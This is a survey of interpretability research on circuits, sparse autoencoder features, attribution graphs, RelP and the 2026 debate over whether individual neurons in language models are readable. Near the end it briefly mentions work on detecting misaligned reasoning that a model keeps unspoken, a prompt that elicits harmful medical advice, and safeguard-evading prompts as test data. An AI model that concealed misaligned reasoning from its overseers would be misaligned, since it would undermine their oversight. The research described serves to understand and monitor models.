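A circuit is a small set of internal units and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Researchers use attribution scores to choose candidate units, usually keeping those that score above a threshold. They then need to test whether the chosen set is enough to account for that behaviour.

They choose a measure m of how well the model does the task, such as the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measure m again. The faithfulness of the circuit is

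(m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m for the full model − m with everything ablated).

To measure completeness, researchers use the same formula but ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name is confusing because a lower value is better and because the property is unrelated to completeness in integrated gradients.

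For example, suppose m is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 with only the circuit intact, and 0.4 with only the circuit ablated. Then the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness is 0.1. Both tests are necessary because models contain backups. If two separate groups of units can each do the whole task, the first group has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the second group still does the task when we remove the first.

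### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they trained on every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. To allow for the SAEs' inaccuracy, they wrote each activation vector as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error and treated both as parts of the model. A circuit could therefore include an "error node", which stands for everything the SAE missed at one point in the model. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

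"Sparse Feature Circuits" compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher", after which the model should prefer "is", and "The teachers", after which it should prefer "are". Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so the paper used IG-activations with ten points. IG can score many features at once as long as none depends on another, so the amount of computation grows with the depth of the model, not the number of features.

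A circuit of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison favors the circuit if it includes error nodes, because each error node is a whole vector. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits did much worse. They tested faithfulness only from the third layer on, because early units tend to respond to specific words, which differed between the prompts used to find the circuits and those used to test them.

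One circuit of 86 nodes, examined by hand, handled sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of the clause about the managers, and a final group promoted the matching verb form. The circuit was small enough for a person to read, but its faithfulness was only 0.21, so it left most of the behaviour unexplained.

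The features were still useful for repairing a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then looked through the features in its circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. The repair didn't require any examples that broke the link between gender and profession.

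### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

SAE features describe the activations at one point in a model, but not how an MLP layer computes its output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In their "cross-layer" version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had 30 million features.

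Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. This isn't accurate enough to explain individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues made a local version for each prompt. They fixed the attention weights and the divisors used in normalization at their values on that prompt, and added error terms so that every layer's output exactly matched the original's.

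With those values fixed, features affect each other through sums. A feature with an activation of 2, connected to a later feature with a weight of 0.5, adds 1 to the later feature's total. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt through the features to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential ones. The default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.

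The test model completed one prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features for saying that word's first letter to features for saying "DAG".

The graph doesn't explain its error nodes, which have no incoming arrows, so a path traced back to one stops there. It also takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

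The local replacement model is built to produce the same output as the original, so matching outputs are not evidence that the two models work the same way. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. Changes made in both models had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore good for suggesting mechanisms, but researchers still have to test each one on the original model.

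Some of the graphs' simplicity may also come from the transcoder. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a transcoder trained separately for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" over several layers, the graph misrepresents that process.

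Ameisen and colleagues also tried neurons in place of learned features, setting every neuron below a chosen activation to zero. The transcoders did substantially better on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object to this comparison because it selects neurons by how strongly they fire. A neuron can fire strongly without affecting the answer, so the fairer test would apply the same gradient-based tracing to neurons.

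### Measuring neurons before the final projection

Arora and colleagues ran that comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using the agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues. For each of four kinds of sentence, they used 300 prompt pairs to score the units and 40 others to test the resulting circuits.

Earlier comparisons with SAEs had counted the entries of an MLP layer's output as neurons, measuring them after the final projection has added up the neurons' output vectors. The first change Arora and colleagues made was to measure the activations before this projection, which are neurons in the narrower sense. They then needed circuits only about one hundredth as large.

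They suggest that this is because the activations have a privileged basis and the MLP output doesn't. The projection also helps explain the gap. One neuron's output vector has thousands of entries, so when the neuron fires, it changes almost the whole MLP output. A circuit made of individual output entries would need most of them to capture that neuron's effect.

Neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits when both were selected with IG. The second change, replacing IG with a method called RelP (relevance patching), closed this gap. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron separately at each token position. RelP also takes one backward pass, while the IG runs used ten.

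Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in two Gemma 2 models, and also when they used a baseline of zero instead of a second prompt. These results are strong evidence that neuron circuits can be as small as SAE circuits, at least on short sentences that test one rule of grammar. But a circuit of 200 neurons would still be harder to understand than one of 200 features if each neuron had several meanings and each feature had only one.

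### How RelP works

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, and Arora and colleagues developed the method at about the same time. It has the same form as attribution patching, but takes the gradient from a modified backward pass based on layer-wise relevance propagation. The model's outputs don't change. On the way back, RelP treats four operations differently:

| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
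|---|---|
| Normalization | The number it divides by counts as a constant |
| Swish, the smoothed ReLU in gated neurons | It counts as multiplication by a constant, the ratio of its output to its input |
| Attention | The attention weights count as constants |
| Multiplying the two readings of a gated neuron | The gradient is halved |

If a gated neuron has a gate reading of 2 and a linear reading of 3, Swish turns the 2 into about 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. RelP replaces Swish with multiplication by 1.76/2 = 0.88, which makes the activation 0.88 × 2 × 3.

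- The gradient for the gate reading is 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, and half of that is 1.32. Multiplying by the reading gives a score of 2.64.
- The gradient for the linear reading is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, and half of that is 0.88. Multiplying by the reading gives 2.64 again.

The two scores add up to the activation, 5.28. With ordinary gradients, they would be about 6.5 and 5.3, together more than twice the activation. Signals pass through many such neurons on their way to the output, so these errors can build up. Arora and colleagues prove that the halving rule keeps the scores adding up to the total.

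To score a neuron, RelP multiplies the modified gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts, or by the activation itself if there is no second prompt.

Jafari and colleagues checked these scores against activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved on attribution patching by a large amount for MLP outputs and the residual stream, but by less for attention. They note that the rules have to be chosen for each architecture.

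RelP did no better than plain attribution patching when Arora and colleagues tested it on circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers. Averaged across circuit sizes, faithfulness differed from 1 by 0.08 for both methods, compared with 0.10 for IG-inputs and 0.16 for IG-activations. Like attribution graphs, RelP also misses neurons that act only by redirecting attention, because it holds attention weights constant.

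### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In a companion study to *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to examine how Claude answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The graphs suggested that the model first retrieves Texas and then its capital. Arora and colleagues later looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

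They explained the sum of the five highest next-token logits and kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of this total. They excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit regardless of task, which left 257. They then picked 23 of these whose automatic descriptions, by Choi and colleagues, were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Examples from the descriptions |
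|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Capitals in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word "state"; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | Phrases that mention a capital |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin.

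The steering is good evidence that most of these groups influence the answer as expected, although Arora and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each group, and a multiplier of −4 is well outside normal use. The match with the categories found in Claude is weaker evidence than it looks, because they already knew those categories when they picked 23 neurons out of 257. Some of the labels are also loose. For example, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

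Their experiment on addition relied less on their judgement. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. For each digit, at least one neuron separated the sums ending in that digit from the others with a score of 0.9 or better, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As a control, they looked for neurons that tracked the answer's remainder after dividing by numbers other than 10. They found almost none except for 2 and 5, whose remainders depend only on the last digit.

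The automatic descriptions rarely included these roles. For example, one neuron helps with addition when the answer ends in 7, but according to its description, it responds to years such as 2017 in texts about American presidents. Attribution across many related prompts revealed its role in addition, which was not apparent from a list of its top examples.

### Describing the graphs automatically

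Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret. They call for better ways to group neurons and describe the groups. The same researchers later tried to automate both steps. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, give each neuron an "attribution profile" for every prompt, which has two parts:

- how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation,
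- how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token.

The token on which a neuron fires is often not what caused it to fire. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

A clustering program then groups neurons whose profiles are similar in both respects. It sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which is high only if both are high. Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions score zero, so they are unlikely to be grouped together.

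Finally, language models write and score descriptions of each group, much as Bills and colleagues' system did for single neurons, but from these profiles instead of activations. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's for eight groups that people had already picked out from the Dallas circuit. For the words that activated a group, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.77 for the model's descriptions and 0.78 for the expert's. For effects on the output, it was 0.81 for the model's and 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison favored the model because the program kept the best of 20 attempts.

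On the full set of questions about capitals, the system sorted the neurons into 64 groups. The intact model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% in answer to the Dallas question. Ablating most groups changed this very little, but a few had clear effects:

| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
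| "not southern capitals" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

The third group normally works against the right answer, so a search only for neurons that support that answer would miss it. Arora and colleagues also applied the system to a prompt that gets the model to give harmful medical advice. They found groups of neurons whose activations they could change to make such advice more or less likely. People still have to choose the number of groups, which determines how finely the graph divides the model's computation.

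## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons are readable

Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of learned features, but this left open whether each neuron has a single meaning. In October and November 2026, researchers at two companies argued that most neurons do have one, and that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues work at Goodfire, an AI startup, and Shone and Dunlap did their research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. If they are right, researchers can study a model directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or transcoder that captures only part of it.

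### Rereading the cats, cars and dogs

Cammarata had helped make the case against reading single neurons. He co-wrote the 2020 essay about neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he started the 2023 project in which GPT-4 described GPT-2's neurons. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread the evidence, though he presents this as a working hypothesis.

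If superposition were the reason neurons respond to several things, many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so knowing which things share a neuron would tell us very little. Cammarata thinks things sharing a neuron are nearly always related.

The Goodfire researcher says that neuron 4e:55 responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Olah and colleagues had rejected a similar explanation because activation maximization produced separate pictures of cats and cars. If the V-shape explanation is right, the neuron should also fire for V shapes that aren't part of a cat or a car, and fire less for cats and cars whose V is hidden.

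The other well-known example was a car detector that feeds into neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah found it in 2019 and concluded that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons, where later neurons could read it back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The example depended on one doing so, but the 2020 essay hadn't tested this. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

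However, other evidence supports superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the early layers of a language model that each fired on many unrelated phrases, but whose sum picked out "social security" almost perfectly. Cammarata's question applies there too, because researchers may be able to decode the sum even if no later neuron uses it.

### Retraining InceptionV1

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

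He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition caused the mixing, we would expect neurons in smaller networks to combine more unrelated things instead.

This is better evidence than the two reinterpreted examples, because the hypotheses predict different results. But the figure depends on what Cammarata counts as easy to interpret. The result also may not carry over to language models, which have far more to represent than an image classifier with a thousand categories. And improvements in training don't always make neurons more readable. In AlexNet, batch normalization raised accuracy slightly but sharply reduced the number of neurons that matched a concept.

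The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it. He tracked the least readable neurons he could find during training and saw them spread into neighbouring concepts, which he calls recursive generalization. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history connects the things the final neuron responds to, which otherwise seem unrelated. The CLIP neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip may be a similar case.

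Knowing this history would help explain why a neuron responds to several things, but it wouldn't make the neuron easier to use as a detector. Someone who sees it fire would still have to work out which of those things is present.

### Nine in ten neurons with one main job

Neurons in current language models can fire in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata calls these directions poles. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that:

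- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots,
- about 7% have two related jobs,
- about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI counted about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In a one-layer model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. These studies used different models, tools and criteria, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the neurons.

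Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds to the *Titanic* when it fires at full strength, and also to other voyages and to steam engines when it fires more weakly. A strict rater could count these as three things, while a lenient one could count them as one thing with offshoots. In small samples that he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. He included an overall estimate only because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

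Some apparent extra functions arose because the tool he used evaluated each firing using only the preceding text. The *Titanic* neuron often fires just before the word "boat", and when he also considered the next word, these firings no longer looked unrelated.

The word "monosemantic", which researchers use for a neuron or feature with one meaning, has the same problem. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds at least five criteria in use. A unit may have to fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect a concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or be impossible to split into smaller parts. The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the *Titanic* neuron could have a short description and still detect the *Titanic* unreliably.

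### Removing the weakest activations

Researchers have a good reason to concentrate on strong activations if weak ones have little effect on what a model does. Tigges and colleagues tested the effect of weak activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. At each token and layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%.

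They also report that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This makes weak activations less of a concern for many purposes, but not all. The loss is an average over ordinary text, so a rare ability could disappear without changing it much. Choi and colleagues found that weaker activations sometimes mattered for the behaviour a user wanted to understand.

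The percentage also depends on which neurons are counted. The model has a "shared expert" that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, if the shared expert's neurons are included. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% limit. The activations are still sparse, but less so than the 7.8% figure implies.

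inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to stay within that limit. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, the share fell as the models grew. But the number rose:

| Family | Range of model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
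| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

These numbers show that labelling every neuron wouldn't make a large model easy to understand, because nobody can read 286,000 labels for each token. They aren't evidence that any individual neuron is hard to read. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for a grammar task because the researchers were explaining one difference between two prompts, rather than everything the model predicts.

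inneratom-ai also found a reason for caution about mixture-of-experts models. A neuron looks selective if its strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. In two models, neurons inside the experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent to them. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, since its choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

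### Testing the new descriptions

Earlier researchers mostly asked whether the texts that activate a neuron have something in common. Tigges and colleagues instead traced which earlier neurons caused each firing and which later neurons it affected. They then grouped similar firings into "modes". Two firings can be in the same mode even if their texts look different, provided the firings have the same role in the model.

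Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for "tornado". The words end in the same three letters, so the second mode may be another case of recursive generalization. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model used these descriptions in three tests:

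1. Detection: predict whether the neuron fires in a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. Simulation: predict the activation on each token, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real activations. In the range of strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
3. Writing: produce new text that activates the neuron. The texts activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

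The detection test is the easiest. The description "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from random text almost as well as the correct one. An accuracy of 95% can also mean many false alarms when firing is rare. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the prediction is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires, we would expect about 50 false alarms for each real firing.

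Simulation is more demanding because it has to predict the activation strength on each token, and it measures the effect on the model. It is similar to the ablation score that Bills and colleagues devised for GPT-2, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The 73% applies only to strong activations and is a share of the maximum loss increase that could be undone. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 could be undone, 73% would mean undoing about 0.0058, or 58% of the total increase.

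The writing test shows that a description can predict new examples, which a summary of a few old ones can't do, but it mainly tests whether the description identifies the strongest trigger. A text about Colorado could produce a record activation in the Colorado neuron without showing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

### Unrelated inputs with one effect

Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream. Their "John" neuron in Llama fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated except that the answer to both is "John", which is what the neuron adds in each case.

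This is possible because a neuron's input and output vectors are separate. Imagine a stream with three dimensions. The first is 1 for text about password cracking, the second is 1 for text about the fourth Gospel, and the third promotes the word "John". A neuron with the input vector (1, 1, 0), no bias and the output vector (0, 0, 2) has an activation of 1 in either case. Each time, it adds (0, 0, 2). Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, but its effect is always to promote "John". (The real neuron fires in the negative direction, so it subtracts its output vector, and the reversed vector promotes "John".)

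Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the J-lens (Jacobian lens). A Jacobian is a table of gradients that shows how each number at the end of a calculation changes with each number at the start. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one linear map for each layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Researchers use this map to read which concepts a vector in the middle of the model represents. Geva and colleagues had multiplied output vectors only by the final weight matrix, so their method left out what later layers do to those vectors.

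Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is partly because each neuron has only one output vector, so we shouldn't expect it to write something new for every input. But that vector could still promote two unrelated concepts, such as cats and cars, and their result suggests such vectors are rare.

The result depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Their improved lens works mostly by discarding groups of positions with poor results. Averaging could also hide a vector whose effect changes with the context. The steering vectors that Hewitt trained had different effects at different strengths. They weren't the output vectors of ordinary neurons, but they are a reason to check the lens by intervening.

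Shone and Dunlap did intervene, switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable, whereas researchers searching for knowledge neurons had looked for only a few per fact.

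Whether to judge neurons by their effects depends on the question. The "John" neuron's output shows what it contributed to an answer, but predicting when it will next fire requires knowing that it responds to both the Gospel and the password program, and presumably to other Johns.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and for steering. They chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions and the J-lens, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The method is useful to someone with no labelled data, and it doesn't require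 every neuron to have a single meaning, because the researchers could choose the clearest ones.

### Random directions and random networks

Descriptions of neurons can be accurate even if neurons aren't special. To show that neurons are special, researchers also need to run the same procedure on something that should have no meaning of its own.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the pictures' emotional content, because it made so many comparisons without correcting for their number that some succeeded by chance. Méloux and colleagues report that attribution, classifiers trained on activations, SAEs and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations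 of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every finding against a specific alternative.

Neurons are usually compared with random directions in the same layer. They were clearly more readable than random directions in AlexNet but not in BERT, where the "neurons" had no privileged basis.

Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of what neurons compute. But their 95% for detection comes from comparing passages that activate a neuron with random passages, not neurons with random directions. The top passages for a random direction often have something in common too, so descriptions of random directions might also do well on this test. The size of the gap between neurons and random directions therefore matters more than the 95%.

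This objection applies less to the finding that most activations can be removed. A random direction mixes thousands of neurons, some of which are nearly always active, so its value will rarely be close to zero.

Even if neurons are easier to understand than random directions, some other set of directions might be easier still. Dey and colleagues found that people could understand principal components more easily than neurons in AlexNet. Nobody has shown this for the retrained InceptionV1.

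### Superposition outside the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, partly agrees with the Goodfire researchers. Linsefors expects a well-trained model that is near its full capacity to compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in the neurons, for four reasons:

1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
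2. The residual stream needs compression much more.
3. Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it saved.
4. A method called VPD, which Goodfire uses to divide a model's weights into components, finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

The second reason is that an MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and every layer has to use the same stream.

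Even if Linsefors is right, a neuron could still have several meanings, as in the earlier example of two neurons that each respond to both cats and cars. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, this can also happen when a network represents features in nonlinear ways. Evidence against superposition therefore isn't enough to show that neurons are readable. Cammarata's examination of the neurons themselves is more relevant.

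Compression in the stream would also make it harder to understand how neurons work together. The direct connection between two neurons in different layers is the dot product of the first one's output vector and the second one's input vector. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and three neurons write (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A later neuron with the input vector (1, 0) has a connection of 1 to the first neuron and 0.6 to the third. If its bias is −0.7, the third neuron alone can never make it fire, but someone reading the weights would still see a large connection and might assume it had a purpose.

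Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study connections like this between learned features. They call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of tokens because the two features never fired together. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, describe neurons as polysemantic and use learned features instead, a view the Goodfire researchers reject. But they wrote in August, before the dispute, and assumed this view without testing it. The interference problem would remain even if every neuron had a perfect label.

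### Objections to the broader claim

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but asks which texts it used. People hope that interpretability will warn them of behaviour they haven't seen before, so a description should be tested on unfamiliar text. The post suggests several kinds:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated process,
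- strings of random words,
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely,
- system prompts and other documents that later stages of training emphasize,
- prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

The post also suggests comparing the description with reading the prompt. An investigator may learn nothing from a label such as "Colorado", even if it predicts the neuron's activity perfectly, because the word is already in the text. The request for unfamiliar text is well justified because the apparent meaning of a neuron in BERT changed with the dataset. Tigges and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens, which makes them less likely to misread a neuron's meaning on ordinary text, but even a collection that large can lack the unusual prompts that matter most for safety.

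Other critics think the essay claims too much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability.

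Much of this is compatible with readable neurons. Even if every neuron had a label, how neurons work together would still be mostly unknown. Cammarata agrees that he hasn't offered a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. "A hunch" seems too dismissive of the retraining experiments, but it is fair to ask for independent tests of the 90% estimate. inneratom-ai plans to test the estimate with a study in which people label neurons.

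In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team, one of the main groups behind learned features, used to focus on fully explaining models by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words. For this work, researchers can use neurons, learned features or neither, depending on what works best.

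### Models trained to have readable neurons

Researchers can also change how they train a model to try to make its neurons readable. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so a person could follow them by hand.

For each of several simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task with all other units fixed at their average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. In one task, the model had to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron activated on either kind of mark, while another had a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head used the first neuron to find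 the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end.

Sparse models take much more computation to train to the same level as ordinary models, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If Cammarata is right about ordinary models, much of this extra computation may not be needed to make individual neurons readable, although sparse weights would still make the connections easier to follow.

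Jacob Drori repeated the main results in 2026 and argued that the circuits may be unfaithful to what the full model does. The search looks for any set of units that does the task, and ablating everything else can change how those units work together. A small example shows why the usual tests may not detect this. Suppose the model's output is

a − b + c,

where all three units equal 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and average 0. The full output is then 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". If we keep only a, we get the same outputs, so its faithfulness is 1. If we ablate only a, b and c cancel and the output is always 0, so its completeness is 0, which is also perfect. But c gets the same perfect results on both tests. The search could return either unit as the whole circuit, and neither answer would reveal that the model uses three units, two of which cancel.
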